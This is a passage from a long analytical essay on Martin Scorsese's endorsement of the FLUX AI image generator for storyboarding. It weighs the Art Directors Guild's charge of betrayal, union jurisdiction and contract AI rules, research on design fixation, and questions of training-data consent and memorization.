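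Filmmaker Magazine reports that the stunt team also did previsualization for a teleportation device that the characters jump through. Christopher Glass, the production designer, said the film had a tenth of the budget of *The Jungle Book*, which he also designed, and less than a tenth as many previsualization artists.

So Riley also found polished pictures worth having, and he paid a person to draw them. He and Scorsese disagree mainly about whether a director should get such pictures from an artist or from software, and less about whether a director needs something better than stick figures.

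### The Marvel remarks

The charge of hypocrisy stems from comments Scorsese made in October 2019, when he told Empire magazine that he had tried to watch Marvel films, "but that's not cinema." He said they were well made but closer to theme parks, not "the cinema of human beings trying to convey emotional, psychological experiences" (Fortune, 2019). In a New York Times op-ed that year, he complained that such films were "variations on a finite number of themes."

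Far Out argues that this phrase describes exactly what is wrong with AI. An image model learns from existing pictures and can presumably only produce variations on them. Scorsese seems to have dropped his own demand that films come from human experience, since he now recommends a machine that has none.

This argument wrongly applies to storyboards a standard that Scorsese set for films. A director could plan a very personal film with generated frames. Human artists, including Karla Ortiz, one of his angriest critics, worked on the storyboards and concept art for the Marvel films he dismissed. He evidently didn't think their work made those films cinema, so he wasn't judging films by how they were planned.

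The charge is stronger if the generated frames influence what the crew builds, because the model's stock version of an old town could then end up on screen in a film by a director who complained about recycled themes. Scorsese can prevent this by rejecting what looks generic, but a busier or less experienced director might not.

Far Out also mentions Scorsese's appearance in *The Mandalorian and Grogu* and asks how Star Wars is any better than Marvel. This is a better example of inconsistency because he had criticized franchise films of this kind, though it has nothing to do with AI.

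Scorsese's endorsement is persuasive because he is known as a defender of cinema. An inconsistency in his views matters because people who think he has abandoned that role have less reason to follow his advice, but it wouldn't show that FLUX is a bad tool.

### The case for Scorsese

Few well-known people in film defended Scorsese by name. Ruimy, who runs the film blog World of Reel, partly defended him, pointing out that Scorsese has rarely hired anyone to draw his storyboards and that the company's tools were for planning films rather than shooting them. But Ruimy expected Scorsese to use AI in the films themselves before the decade ends.

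Scorsese's openness counts in his favor. If he had used FLUX in secret, as Riley would have preferred, artists would have had no chance to object, and other directors would have learned nothing from his experience. He knows better than almost anyone what a storyboard has to do, so his opinion of a storyboarding tool is worth hearing. His opinion would be more useful if he had shown the frames he rejected or had a production designer explain what was usable.

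Someone with a financial interest can still give a sincere endorsement. Companies tend to choose advisers who already like their products, and Scorsese had spoken hopefully about new technology for years. His financial interest is a reason to check what he says against other evidence, but there is little of it.

The Playlist defends Scorsese by arguing that he might use his influence to steer AI in a more ethical direction. An adviser is better placed to do this than a director posting angrily on X. However, the company has said only that he is helping it "shape visual intelligence" while keeping human judgment at the center, and neither he nor the company has named any change he asked for. His statement doesn't mention pay or credit for the artists whose pictures such models are trained on.

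## Collaboration: the guild's charge of betrayal

The Art Directors Guild's statement of 9 June is only two paragraphs long, and most coverage quoted its last few words, "a betrayal of the collaborative nature of cinema." In the full text, which The Playlist reproduced, the guild makes a broader and somewhat less personal complaint than that line suggests.

### What the guild wrote

In the first paragraph, the guild accuses Scorsese of turning his back on the artists who helped him make his best-known films. It quotes his question about how a director communicates what is in his head to the cast and crew, then claims that his solution is to have software do work that union contracts reserve for guild members. The guild argues that by promoting FLUX, he "circumvents the input" of art directors, graphic artists, illustrators, production designers, scenic artists and set designers.

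That is an odd list for a dispute about storyboards. It leaves out storyboard artists, unless the guild counted them as illustrators, and includes scenic artists, whose work a picture on a laptop can't replace. The guild evidently saw the video as a threat to the whole art department, which makes some sense because much of what Scorsese showed was closer to concept art than to a storyboard.

The second paragraph is about the technology. The guild writes that FLUX probably depends on copyrighted work taken without consent, and it praises its members' skills. It uses the word "betrayal" only in the last sentence, to describe the idea that AI could have "mimicked or outshone" those members. Taken literally, the guild is calling that belief a betrayal of the way people make films. Its accusation against Scorsese himself is that he turned his back.

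Scorsese never said that FLUX could outshine anyone. He came closest when he claimed that it let him work faster "without sacrificing quality or craft," which implies that he didn't miss whatever an artist might have added to that scene. The guild also left out half of his answer. In the statement that Black Forest Labs published, he says he shares the pictures with his colleagues "for them to build on to enrich cinematic intelligence." The guild used "cinematic intelligence" to mean what the AI produces, whereas Scorsese used it for something his colleagues enrich.

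The guild didn't set out its case as a formal argument, but it can be reconstructed in four premises:

1. Directors have long worked with artists to decide what their films will look like.
2. Scorsese and Black Forest Labs offer FLUX as a way to do part of that work.
3. By promoting FLUX, Scorsese treats the artists' contribution as replaceable.
4. A director who owes his films partly to such artists wrongs them by treating them this way.

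The claim about directors and artists is true of the film industry and of Scorsese's sets. It is less true of his storyboards, many of which he has long drawn himself, as Kaye pointed out. It is also hard to deny that FLUX can do some of the work, because the company recommends it for storyboards and concept art. The main disagreement is about whether Scorsese treated the artists as replaceable and, if he did, whether that amounts to betrayal. That depends first on what the artists contribute.

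### Between the director's idea and the set

A director's idea for a set is usually too vague to build. If the script calls for a small-town railway station, the production designer has to work out how old the town is, who paid for the station and how well it is maintained, and choose materials and proportions that show this. An illustrator who paints the station makes some of these decisions too, because the painting has to show a roof and a time of day. But the director can ask the illustrator why the roof is tin, and the illustrator can ask whether the platform should be crowded.

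Much of the department's value comes from its objections. The production designer may know that a town of that size wouldn't have had electric lamps, or that the clock tower the director loves would use up the money for two other sets. A set designer may find that the platform is too short for the train, or that a wall has to come out to fit the camera. The director can overrule some of these objections, but not the ones about physical limits, and the discussion often changes the scene as well as the set.

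The designers also do research that nobody else on the production has time for. Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *Generative AI as a Mediator in Creator Collaboration*, studied ten writers and ten visual designers in the South Korean game industry through interviews and design workshops. Like a film director, the writers have a world in mind and need someone else to draw it. One designer described having to find out how people wore medieval armor and why its makers had designed it that way.

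Scorsese has relied heavily on such people. His most frequent production designer, Dante Ferretti, worked on nine of his films and won Academy Awards for *The Aviator* and *Hugo*. For *Gangs of New York*, Ferretti rebuilt part of 19th-century Manhattan at the Cinecittà studios in Rome.

Jack Fisk's work on *Killers of the Flower Moon*, about the murders of Osage people for their oil wealth in 1920s Oklahoma, shows how much a designer can add to a director's short brief. Scorsese wanted the film to be "wide, big, like a western," according to The Film Experience's *Jack Fisk*. Fisk searched local records for the houses where the real people had lived, looked through old buildings for foundations from the period, and worked from the train station's original plans. His team built more than 40 interior sets, as well as entire houses.

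Fisk also visited the Osage families' actual homes, according to *How "Killers of the Flower Moon" Production Designer Jack Fisk Created 1920s Oklahoma*, published by the Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade association. *Killers of the Flower Moon* was his first film with Scorsese, who had called him because of his experience with outdoor sets, according to Dezeen's *Production design makes you "feel like a detective"*. In a later interview with the American Society of Cinematographers, Scorsese praised him as "quite exacting about historical research," down to textures and objects. Scorsese said the production also consulted Osage historians on every choice.

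If Scorsese had typed his five-word brief into FLUX, he would have had a western town within seconds, probably one that looked like the towns in other westerns. Page's *How 'Killers of the Flower Moon' reimagined one of America's most heinous crimes* describes one of Fisk's tasks, which was to recreate the house where a bomb killed Bill and Rita Smith in 1923. A generated house might have been convincing, but it would not have shown anyone what the Smiths' house looked like. Scorsese could have given the model old plans and photographs as reference images, but only after someone had found them.

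Fisk could have done the same research after receiving a generated picture. The picture would have done harm if it had made the research seem unnecessary, or if Scorsese had grown attached to a version of the town that the records contradicted.

### One scene, planned four ways

Whether FLUX replaces this kind of contribution depends on how a director uses it. Suppose a director has to plan a scene in which a woman gets off a train at a small-town station.

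The director might draw the scene alone in pencil, with a rectangle for the station. No storyboard artist takes part, but the production designer still has almost everything to decide, so the collaboration between director and designer is intact. Scorsese has worked this way for most of his life, and the guild doesn't seem to have minded. Leaving out the storyboard artist therefore can't be a betrayal in itself, or his pencil drawings would have been one too.

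A director who draws badly, or wants something more presentable, might make a sketch and have an artist redraw it, as Boots Riley did. Besides tidying the lines, a good artist may notice that the woman would have to walk through the train to reach the exit, or suggest hiding her face until the third frame. If the director has FLUX make the clean version instead, this part of the collaboration is lost. Scorsese has rarely hired anyone for it, so the loss would fall mostly on artists working for directors who follow his advice.

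In another version, the director generates a picture of the station and gives it to the production designer as a starting point, so the collaboration starts later. The designer can still do research, object to the clock tower and propose a different building, but is responding to a station that already has a roof, a color and a style. An illustrator who would have painted the first picture joins later or not at all.

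If the director tells the designer to build exactly what is in the picture, the collaboration on how the station looks is mostly lost. The crew still has to make measured drawings and invent whatever is behind the camera, but these are practical problems within a design that is already fixed. A director could give the same order about a photograph, so the loss comes more from the order than from the software, though a picture of this exact scene makes the order more tempting.

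The guild's charge fits this last case best. It also fits a director who uses FLUX in place of a storyboard artist, at least if they would otherwise have hired one. But Scorsese described giving his designers the pictures as a starting point.

### "For them to build on"

Scorsese named three recipients of the pictures: the production designer, the cinematographer and an "art designer," which isn't a standard job title and probably means the art director. If they do develop the pictures, the guild is wrong to say that he circumvents production designers and art directors. They would get a clearer idea of what he wants and could then do what Fisk did.

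Scorsese hasn't made this argument to the guild in public. Sances (2026), in *Scorsese Embraces AI Storyboarding But Guilds Call It 'Betrayal' of Human Craft*, noted that he had offered no point-by-point rebuttal. Sances still defended him, arguing that calling him a traitor for trying out a tool "risks looking more like resistance to change than defense of craft." That is a fair objection to the guild's tone, but Scorsese also appeared in the company's advertising for the tool.

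His reply also leaves out illustrators and storyboard artists, who might otherwise have drawn the pictures he was handing over. The people he listed are senior and would have a place on the film however he made his storyboards. He can truthfully say that he still collaborates with his production designer even if the production hires fewer people to draw.

Some designers use image generators themselves. Filmmaker Magazine's *Artistic Outputs* quotes Schaedler, a designer who was using 3D software in 2003, when nobody else in the art department knew how, and who sees radical new possibilities in programs like Midjourney. Production Designers Collective's *Should we use artificial intelligence in production design?* calls AI both "fascinating and challenging," and welcomes the ability to visualize ideas in seconds. So the software can have a place in the art department, and the argument is partly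 about who operates it. Kim and colleagues found the same division in the game industry, where writers wanted AI to turn their text directly into images, while designers wanted to keep control of the images and manage the prompts themselves.

*CineVision* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that generated pictures help colleagues understand each other. The paper presents a storyboarding system for directors and cinematographers, with preset styles that include one named after Scorsese. To test it, 12 pairs of people each had 50 minutes to storyboard a six-line conversation between two characters. Four pairs used CineVision, four used the image generator DALL·E 3 and four drew by hand. Each participant then rated, from 1 to 7, how well they thought their partner had understood their intentions. The average was 6.5 with CineVision, 5.12 with DALL·E 3 and 4.13 with hand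 drawing, and the overall difference was statistically significant.

This only partly supports Scorsese's claim that such pictures convey his ideas more clearly. Eighteen of the 24 participants were amateurs. The researchers observed that pairs who drew well also communicated better, so someone who has drawn storyboards for 70 years probably has less to gain. The participants rated how well they felt understood, which doesn't show whether their partners could have shot what they had in mind. Ordinary image generation, which is closer to what Scorsese did in the video, helped less than the specialized system. The pairs using DALL·E 3 spent a lot of their time rewording prompts and regenerating pictures.

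The director and cinematographer in each pair also made their storyboard together in the same room. Participants who used CineVision tried out each other's suggestions and argued about which version worked better. In Scorsese's "private room," by contrast, colleagues see the picture once the director is happy with it. Wei and colleagues warned that even with their shared system, the director's new control over the image could reduce the cinematographer to "technical execution." A production designer who receives a finished-looking set has the same reason to worry.

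### Whether a finished picture narrows the design

Even if Scorsese sincerely wants his designers to build on a picture, he may get fewer ideas from them because they have seen it. Concept artists have a similar complaint. Spilled's *Concept artists say AI-generated reference images are adding work* reports that clients in games and entertainment now bring AI pictures and ask for something like them, which makes more work for the artists. The article summarizes another outlet's interviews, so its evidence is artists' complaints rather than measurements.

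Psychologists call the broader problem design fixation: sticking to a familiar idea or example without realizing it. In Jansson and Smith's classic 1991 experiments, one group of designers received a problem with an example solution and another received only the problem. Both groups produced about the same number of designs, but the designs by those who saw the example resembled it more.

Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, tested whether AI images make this better or worse. They asked 60 people with some experience of visual design, many of them students, to sketch as many ideas as they could for a chatbot's avatar in 20 minutes. Everyone saw the same example avatar, captioned as for reference only. Twenty worked without further help, 20 could search Google Images, and 20 could generate pictures with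 Midjourney. Two raters counted how many of the example's 14 distinctive features appeared in each sketch.

The AI group copied the most. A typical sketch copied about 3.3 of the 14 features when people worked without help, 4.6 with image search and 4.9 with Midjourney, based on estimates converted from the scale of the researchers' statistical model. There was strong evidence that both tools increased copying, but the gap between the two was small. The AI group probably also produced fewer and less varied sketches than the unaided group, though the researchers were less certain of this. The image search group's sketches were fewer and less varied still.

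The result is awkward for the guild as well as for Scorsese, because looking through ordinary pictures, the kind directors have long shown their designers, was nearly as bad as generating new ones. One important difference from Scorsese's setup is that the participants wrote their own prompts, so they were more like a production designer using Midjourney than like one who receives a picture from the director.

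The example avatar is closer to his situation, because someone in charge gave it to the participants and told them it was only a reference. But everyone in the experiment saw it, so the researchers couldn't measure its influence. A few of the features might have appeared in any sketch of a friendly chatbot. A better test would give some production designers a written brief, others a pencil storyboard and others a photorealistic frame, then compare the sets they propose. There doesn't seem to be any such published study.

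Professional designers may resist the effect better than students, but *FocusGen* (2026), a paper on a tool for exploring design ideas, cites research showing that fixation affects experts as well as novices. The results for AI are also mixed. According to the review in *Inkspire* (2025), one AI system gave people more inspiration than search tools did, and designers explored more ideas with a system that accepted visual input than with text prompts alone. A director who starts from a sketch may therefore get more varied results than one who describes a town in words, as Scorsese did in the video.

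A narrower range of ideas isn't always bad for a film. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) summarizes research on online design contests, where entries were better on average but much less original when designers could see the leading entries than when those were hidden. A director who knows what he wants may be glad to accept this trade-off. Two writers in the study by Kim and colleagues said drafts turned out better when the team settled on a clear direction early.

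But the trade only works if the picture shows what the director wants, and a generated picture always contains details nobody asked for. *PrevizWhiz* (2026), which describes an AI previsualization system, reports that the system's more "creative" modes sometimes departed from the request and added movements or emotions that could mislead colleagues early in planning. One of the Korean designers likewise feared that wrong information from AI could send a whole team in the wrong direction.

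A clear picture can also remove useful uncertainty. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who only partly understood each other came up with new interpretations. "Like a western" was vague enough that Fisk could take it in directions Scorsese hadn't planned. He would have had less freedom with a photorealistic image of a street, even if Scorsese had told him to ignore half of it.

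Scorsese could reduce the risk fairly easily. He could ask for the designer's first ideas before showing his own pictures, or send pictures of several very different stations instead of one that looks finished. Either would take up a little of the time he praised FLUX for saving.

### Betrayal or ingratitude

In the strictest sense, betrayal means breaking an obligation to someone who relied on it. No one has reported that Scorsese promised storyboard artists he would keep hiring them, or told his designers he would never use AI. The artists on his earlier films were presumably paid for their work. Unless the union's contract gave him a duty he ignored, he didn't betray them in this sense.

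People also call disloyalty betrayal, even when no promise was broken. Suppose a restaurant owner built her reputation on one baker's bread, then appeared in an advertisement for a machine that makes bread without bakers. She is free to buy the machine, and she has paid for every loaf. The baker would still feel betrayed, and most people would understand why, particularly if the advertisement never mentioned him.

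The guild opens by appealing to this kind of loyalty. It reminds readers that artists helped Scorsese "throughout his career," which would be irrelevant if he had simply broken a rule. The argument is strongest for designers and illustrators, to whom he owes a great deal, and weaker for storyboard artists, whom he seldom needed. Yet by Piwoński's secondhand account, storyboards angered the guild's members most.

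A director can be grateful to his collaborators and still change how he works. Otherwise, Scorsese would have had to keep hiring Ferretti instead of calling Fisk. He mainly owes it to them to acknowledge what they did and to avoid suggesting that films could do without them. His praise for Fisk shows that he has given such acknowledgment elsewhere. But in the statement for Black Forest Labs, he described getting a picture from his head to the crew as a problem that had "always" existed, and gave no credit to the artists who have spent their careers solving it for directors.

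That omission is ungrateful, and he could have fixed it with a sentence, but "betrayal" is too strong a word for it alone. The word would be more accurate if he had told designers to copy generated sets, or had recommended FLUX knowing that it would put illustrators out of work. There is no evidence that he told designers to do this. Whether the other charge holds depends partly on how such tools affect employment, and if they do put artists out of work, a friendlier statement would have been little comfort.

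## Jurisdiction: whose work is a storyboard?

In the statement that The Playlist reproduced, the Art Directors Guild also accused Scorsese of wanting FLUX to do jobs that are "rightfully the jurisdiction" of the guild's artists and designers. In a labor dispute, jurisdiction means the kinds of work that a union contract reserves for the employees it covers. If a contract reserved storyboards, a film company that let a director make them with FLUX could owe the union money. But "rightfully" suggests a looser claim than a contractual one, and the guild didn't name an employer, a film or a contract clause.

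### What the guild counts as its work

The guild's claim accurately describes its members' work. According to the Art Directors Guild's *Join* page, illustrators "develop illustrations to communicate the sequence, action, and composition of a scene," which describes storyboarding without using the word. They also design vehicles, creatures, characters and scenery, so the entry covers the kind of concept art that Scorsese generated in the video. On the guild's *Board* page, its president, Dina Lipton, describes protecting "the jurisdiction of all crafts" as an important part of the guild's work.

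The guild doesn't represent every storyboard artist. O'Reilly's *Unions*, a chapter from an older handbook on storyboarding, lists separate IATSE locals for live action and animation. Live-action storyboard artists then belonged to Local 790, the local for illustrators and matte artists. The guild now represents those crafts. Animation artists belong to Local 839, the Animation Guild.

A recruiting page doesn't bind any employer, however, and the guild has used the word "jurisdiction" before for work it was still trying to win. In 2011 it launched a website for previsualization artists, where it wrote that it "has jurisdiction over previs," according to Below the Line, a trade publication for film crews. It argued that their work was much like its members' own. But the site's purpose was to show these artists how to organize their workplaces and join, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Art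 Directors Guild makes designs on 'previs' workers* (2011), so guild contracts probably didn't cover them yet.

### How a union gets jurisdiction

In American film, a union can enforce its jurisdiction only against employers that have a contract with it. The guild's main contract is the *Basic Agreement* (2024), which IATSE negotiated with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios. The agreement covers 14 West Coast locals, including the guild.

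To claim a storyboard under this contract, the guild would have to show that the job belongs to a covered craft. The Basic Agreement doesn't define "storyboard" or "illustrator". It refers to separate agreements for each local, which describe the crafts in detail. A new craft comes under the contract if the producers recognize the union as representing the people who do it, or if the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees union elections, designates the union as their representative.

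The employer also has to be a party to the contract. In the Basic Agreement, "Producer" means a company that has signed it, not a person with a producer credit. The printed list of companies includes Apple Studios, Netflix Studios and Paramount Pictures, but not Black Forest Labs. So the guild had no obvious employer to pursue over the video itself, even though Black Forest Labs staff typed the prompts.

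A company that has signed the contract breaches it by giving an outsider a job reserved for illustrators. The union can then file a formal claim, called a grievance, and may take it to an arbitrator. If no contract reserves the job, the union can still complain that a director broke with custom by not hiring an illustrator, but it has nothing to enforce.

Arbitrators, too, often look at past practice when a contract is ambiguous. That practice would help Scorsese, since directors have long drawn their own storyboards.

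The guild's statement reads as a complaint about custom. It doesn't accuse any company of breaking a contract or mention a grievance, and there is no public sign that the guild filed one.

### New York, Los Angeles and abroad

Scorsese recorded the video in his New York office, and much of the art department work in New York belongs to a different IATSE local, United Scenic Artists, Local USA 829. The union's *Motion Picture Production Agreement with Major Producers* (2024) covers productions in the city's five boroughs, Nassau County and the Meadowlands in New Jersey. If Scorsese made a film there, the Art Directors Guild might not have jurisdiction over its storyboards.

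The New York contract also places few limits on who can make storyboards. Under it, the art director or production designer "may execute and be responsible for" illustrations and "continuity sketches," an older name for storyboards. Its job classifications don't include storyboard artists or illustrators. An attached letter requires all scenic painting to go to employees the contract covers, but it has no such rule for sketches, so it would be hard to argue that a director who made some in Manhattan had taken reserved work.

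The two locals' territories overlap. If a production based elsewhere brings an art director from another union to New York, the producer can choose which union's contract applies. The Basic Agreement covers people hired in Los Angeles County to work elsewhere, so it would apply to an illustrator hired there for a film in Oklahoma. Crews in other parts of the country have a separate agreement, according to ABC News' *Hollywood crews, studios reach tentative contract deal* (2024).

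Filming abroad can remove most of the protection. When a company hires someone in New York to work outside the United States, the New York contract requires the company only to contribute to their benefit plans. On a production like *Gangs of New York*, which Scorsese made in Rome, an art director hired in New York today couldn't rely on the contract's AI terms.

Lindsay names Apple and Studiocanal as co-producers of *What Happens at Night*. Both the Los Angeles and New York contracts list Apple Studios, but neither lists Studiocanal. One of the contracts may have covered the film's art department, depending on which company employed the crew and where it hired them. Even if Scorsese used FLUX to prepare the film, the guild wouldn't automatically have a claim.

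### The 2024 rules on AI

The Basic Agreement's main rules on AI are in Article L, which took effect on 4 August 2024. It defines generative AI as a kind of machine learning that creates new content, including images, so FLUX qualifies. The New York contract has an almost identical article.

Article L lets companies use AI for the creative parts of a film and require covered employees to use an AI system or work with its output. Employees who write prompts as part of their covered work keep the pay and protections of the contract. Employees ordered to use AI can ask for a consultation, but the company has to grant one only if the production has time, and the company doesn't need their agreement.

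The union can also request a quarterly meeting with each company, at which the company must identify significant new AI tools that may affect employees. At most eight union representatives can attend, and all must sign a confidentiality agreement, so an illustrator may never hear what the union learned about a studio's plans. Article L doesn't require a company to notify the union before it uses AI on a particular film.

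The protection against displacement, meaning the loss of paid work to a tool or to someone using it, is narrow. A company "will not require an employee to provide prompts" for union work in a way that displaces a covered employee. This rule doesn't generally prohibit replacing people with AI.

In Loeb & Loeb's *How IATSE's AI Protections Are More Evolved Than the Other Guilds* (2024), Ivy Kagan Bierman, who heads the law firm's entertainment labor practice, described the protection more broadly. She said of the tentative deal that the union was "putting it on the producer not to use it to displace employees," and was also stopping one employee's use of AI from displacing another. The final text supports only her second claim.

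Enforcement is also limited. The union can take a breach of Article L to arbitration and win money, but the arbitrator can't stop the company from using the AI system or the pictures it generates.

A letter attached to the Basic Agreement gives the union somewhat more leverage. At the union's request, a company must negotiate over the effects of AI on employees, as the law requires. Many local agreements also have clauses on technological change, which may impose further duties. The letter extends such clauses to locals that lacked them. But a temporary test of whether an AI system works doesn't count as a technological change. Scorsese's trial of FLUX on one scene, as he describes it, sounds much like such a test, if a covered company arranged it.

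### A director who makes his own storyboards

Suppose a director on a film under the Basic Agreement uses FLUX at home to work out a scene and keeps the pictures to himself. Article L doesn't prevent this, because nobody has required a covered employee to write prompts. To stop him, the guild would need a clause in its own local agreement that reserved storyboards for illustrators even when a director wanted to make his own. It would then have to explain why directors' pencil drawings hadn't broken the same rule.

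Scorsese recommends sharing the pictures with the production designer. Under Article L, the company can require the designer to work with the pictures. The designer has a right to a consultation when ordered to "use an AI System," but the clause doesn't mention orders to use pictures that somebody else generated. A designer told to copy a street generated by FLUX might therefore have no right to discuss it under this clause. This gap is significant because such an order leaves the designer the least room to contribute.

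### A studio that replaces a storyboard artist

Suppose the studio has hired a storyboard artist, then asks the director to use FLUX instead and lets the artist go. This is close to what the guild fears, but the displacement clause fits it poorly. The clause concerns prompts that an employee writes "in the performance of bargaining unit work," meaning work the union contract covers, but directors have their own union and contract.

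The guild could argue that storyboarding is union work whoever does it, so the director's prompts are too. The studio would reply that the clause protects covered employees from orders to write such prompts, and that the director isn't a covered employee. The studio probably has the better argument, though the text doesn't settle the point.

The guild might do better to rely on its local agreement. Article L leaves existing rights as they were, so if that agreement already reserves the job for an illustrator, the studio can't avoid that requirement by switching to FLUX. The guild could also invoke a technological-change clause or ask to negotiate the effects on its members. If another company's staff typed the prompts, as in Scorsese's video, the Basic Agreement's article on subcontracting would probably matter too.

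### An illustrator who has to use FLUX

The rules are clearest for an illustrator covered by the guild's contract. The studio can tell the illustrator to make the storyboards with FLUX, and the work remains union work. The illustrator can request a consultation but can't refuse just because they would rather draw.

The studio also has to protect the illustrator from legal claims over the pictures. If a photographer sued over a generated frame, the studio would have to provide a lawyer and cover the necessary costs. This protection applies only if the illustrator followed the studio's AI policies, disclosed the use of AI, and did not cause the harm through gross negligence or deliberate misconduct.

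The displacement clause could matter here if other illustrators were working on the film. Suppose the studio employs two illustrators, orders one to finish all the storyboards with FLUX, and dismisses the other. The guild would have a strong case, because the studio required one employee to write prompts and another lost work as a result.

But if the studio planned to use FLUX from the start and hired only one illustrator, nobody would lose a job they already had. The guild could argue that not hiring a second illustrator is also displacement, but Article L doesn't define the word. It is also unclear how the clause would apply if the illustrator volunteered to use FLUX, since the studio wouldn't have required it. The contract therefore helps people who already have jobs much more than those a studio never hires.

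### The next negotiations

The Basic Agreement expires on 31 July 2027, and the New York contract two months later. If either side gives notice by 1 May 2027 that it wants to renegotiate the Basic Agreement, talks would begin within 30 days of that date. The guild's attack on Scorsese therefore came roughly a year before its next chance to change the rules.

IATSE has been preparing for AI to play a larger part in its work. In October 2026 it appointed Jillian Arnold, a video engineer, as its first labor and technology intelligence officer (Manfredi, 2026). Arnold led the union's AI subcommittee in the 2024 negotiations and will take part in future ones (Labor Heritage Foundation, 2026). She wants crew members to help shape AI tools, which is a different aim from keeping the tools out. On 4 December, IATSE (2026) announced a partnership with the Mozilla Foundation to study and address the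 effects of AI. Neither the appointment nor the partnership is a contract demand.

The Animation Guild already has terms that the Art Directors Guild might want. Its 2024 contract provides for written notice about AI and lets members consult with the production and suggest tools that don't use generative AI, according to Animation Magazine's *Animation Guild Members Ratify New Contract* (2024). With similar notice for live-action films, the Art Directors Guild could learn of a studio's plan to generate storyboards with AI in time to object.

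The writers' and actors' contracts mainly cover scripts and performances, so they have little bearing on who makes a storyboard. The directors' contract is more relevant, because restrictions on storyboards could affect how directors prepare a film. It runs until 30 June 2030, according to AMPTP's *2026-30 DGA Basic Agreement Wage Tables* (2026), so in 2027 the Art Directors Guild will be negotiating with studios that have already settled with the directors.

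To secure the jurisdiction it claimed in its statement, the guild could demand that only covered employees generate storyboards or concept art for a covered film. Studios would probably resist, since Article L now gives them so much freedom. Directors might object too, if the rule stopped them from planning their own shots. A narrower rule could apply only when a generated picture goes to the art department as a design to build from. That would protect the work the guild has the strongest claim to, while letting directors keep making rough storyboards for themselves.

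## Consent: was FLUX built on artists' work?

The Art Directors Guild, in a statement that The Playlist printed, describes the copyrighted work behind generative AI as "likely scraped from the internet without consent, credit, compensation, or transparency," and as "likely stolen." The *Castlevania* director Samuel Deats simply called it stolen in a post that The A.V. Club quoted.

These charges combine four questions. Did Black Forest Labs train FLUX on copyrighted pictures? Did the people who made them agree? Did the company break the law? And if it didn't, did it still wrong the artists? The answers can differ, because a licensed photograph is still copyrighted, and a court may excuse copying that no owner agreed to.

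The guild states as fact that the pictures are copyrighted, which is a safe assumption because copyright protects nearly every recent photograph or drawing from the moment someone makes it. It says "likely" because it is only inferring that companies scraped them (used a program to collect them automatically from websites). Deats stated as fact something that nobody outside the company can check.

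### What a model learns from a portfolio

Suppose a film illustrator's online portfolio includes a painting of a snowy village street that she made for a studio. The studio probably owns the copyright, as American employers usually do with work made on the job, so it could license the painting to an AI company without asking her. The company would then have the legal owner's consent but not the artist's.

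Now suppose the painting and its caption end up in a training set. The software mixes the painting's compressed code, *x*, with random noise, *ε*, using a number *t* between 0 and 1 to set the proportions:

*z* = (1 − *t*)*x* + *tε*

When *t* is 0.1, the street is still mostly visible, and by 0.9 noise almost hides it. The network receives the mixture, the value of *t* and the caption, and estimates *ε* − *x*, the direction from the picture to the noise. The finished model reverses this direction to make a frame. During training, the software squares the error in the estimate and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the error slightly smaller. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025), the company's paper on one of its editing models, gives this formula.

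Heavy noise hides the street, so the network can guess well only if it has learned what winter villages tend to look like, with snow on the roofs and lamps lighting the ground beneath them. The illustrator's painting contributes a tiny correction, as do thousands of other pictures of snow.

### What stays in the model

The model doesn't store its training pictures as files, and it is too small to hold them all. The downloadable version of FLUX.1 Kontext has 12 billion weights, which take up about 24 gigabytes at two bytes each. Black Forest Labs hasn't said how many images it used for that model, but if it used a billion, there would be 24 bytes for each, just enough to store the words "village street in winter."

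But this is an average, and models memorize some pictures far better than others. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, tested Stable Diffusion with captions from the most heavily duplicated images in its training set. The researchers generated 175 million pictures and found roughly a hundred near-copies of training images. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of such research, reports that the near-copies included portraits and company logos, and that removing duplicates before training reduces such copying.

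Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted largely intact training images from several systems, including Midjourney and some whose makers had removed duplicates from the training data. These were deliberate attacks, though, and *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that earlier methods depended on help such as known captions or access to the training data, which an ordinary user wouldn't have.

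These results suggest which of the illustrator's pictures would be most at risk, though none of them shows what FLUX can reproduce. A model probably couldn't reproduce the village street if it appeared on only one web page, but it might well reproduce a famous film poster, if she had painted one, because thousands of sites would carry copies of it.

### Copying a style

A model can also imitate her style without reproducing any one painting. Copyright protects particular pictures but not style, so this may be legal even when it is unwelcome.

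The crudest method is to put the artist's name in the prompt. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) found that in FLUX.1-dev, one version of the model, names often had little or no effect, and the images had nearly the same photorealistic style with or without them. This doesn't prove that the model wasn't trained on those artists' work, because the training captions may have left out their names.

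Someone could instead train an existing model further on the illustrator's portfolio. According to *StyleGuard* (2025), as few as 20 works can be enough, and she has 60 online. Batifol and colleagues show that FLUX.1 Kontext needs just one input picture to apply its style to new scenes, such as a jazz duo of owls.

A producer could therefore upload the illustrator's picture of the village street and ask for a harbor in the same style, even if FLUX had never trained on her work. The illustrator would have good reason to be angry, but the harbor picture wouldn't be evidence that Black Forest Labs had trained FLUX on her portfolio.

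### What Black Forest Labs has disclosed

Black Forest Labs has disclosed very little about the training data for FLUX.2, the model in Scorsese's video. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* (2026) found no list of data sources. NVIDIA's *flux.2-klein-4b* (2026), a page for a small version of the model, lists the size of the training set and the method of collection as "Undisclosed." Black Forest Labs' own model card, *FLUX.2 dev*, describes how the company filtered the data for sexual and illegal content, which is a separate issue from consent.

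The company was no more open about earlier models. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025), which reconstructs the design of FLUX.1 from published code, notes that the company never disclosed the dataset. Batifol and colleagues wrote that they "collect and curate millions" of image pairs for Kontext, but did not say where the pairs came from. They gave more detail about the 108 pictures behind their test set, which included personal photographs, public domain images and art that its makers had released under Creative Commons licenses.

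Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), which the company last revised on the day of the guild's statement, covers the whole FLUX family in three paragraphs. It lists synthetic data and data from third parties, contractors, users and the company itself, and dates the start of collection to about 2024. The California law behind the page requires developers to disclose whether their data includes copyrighted material, but the page doesn't include that information.

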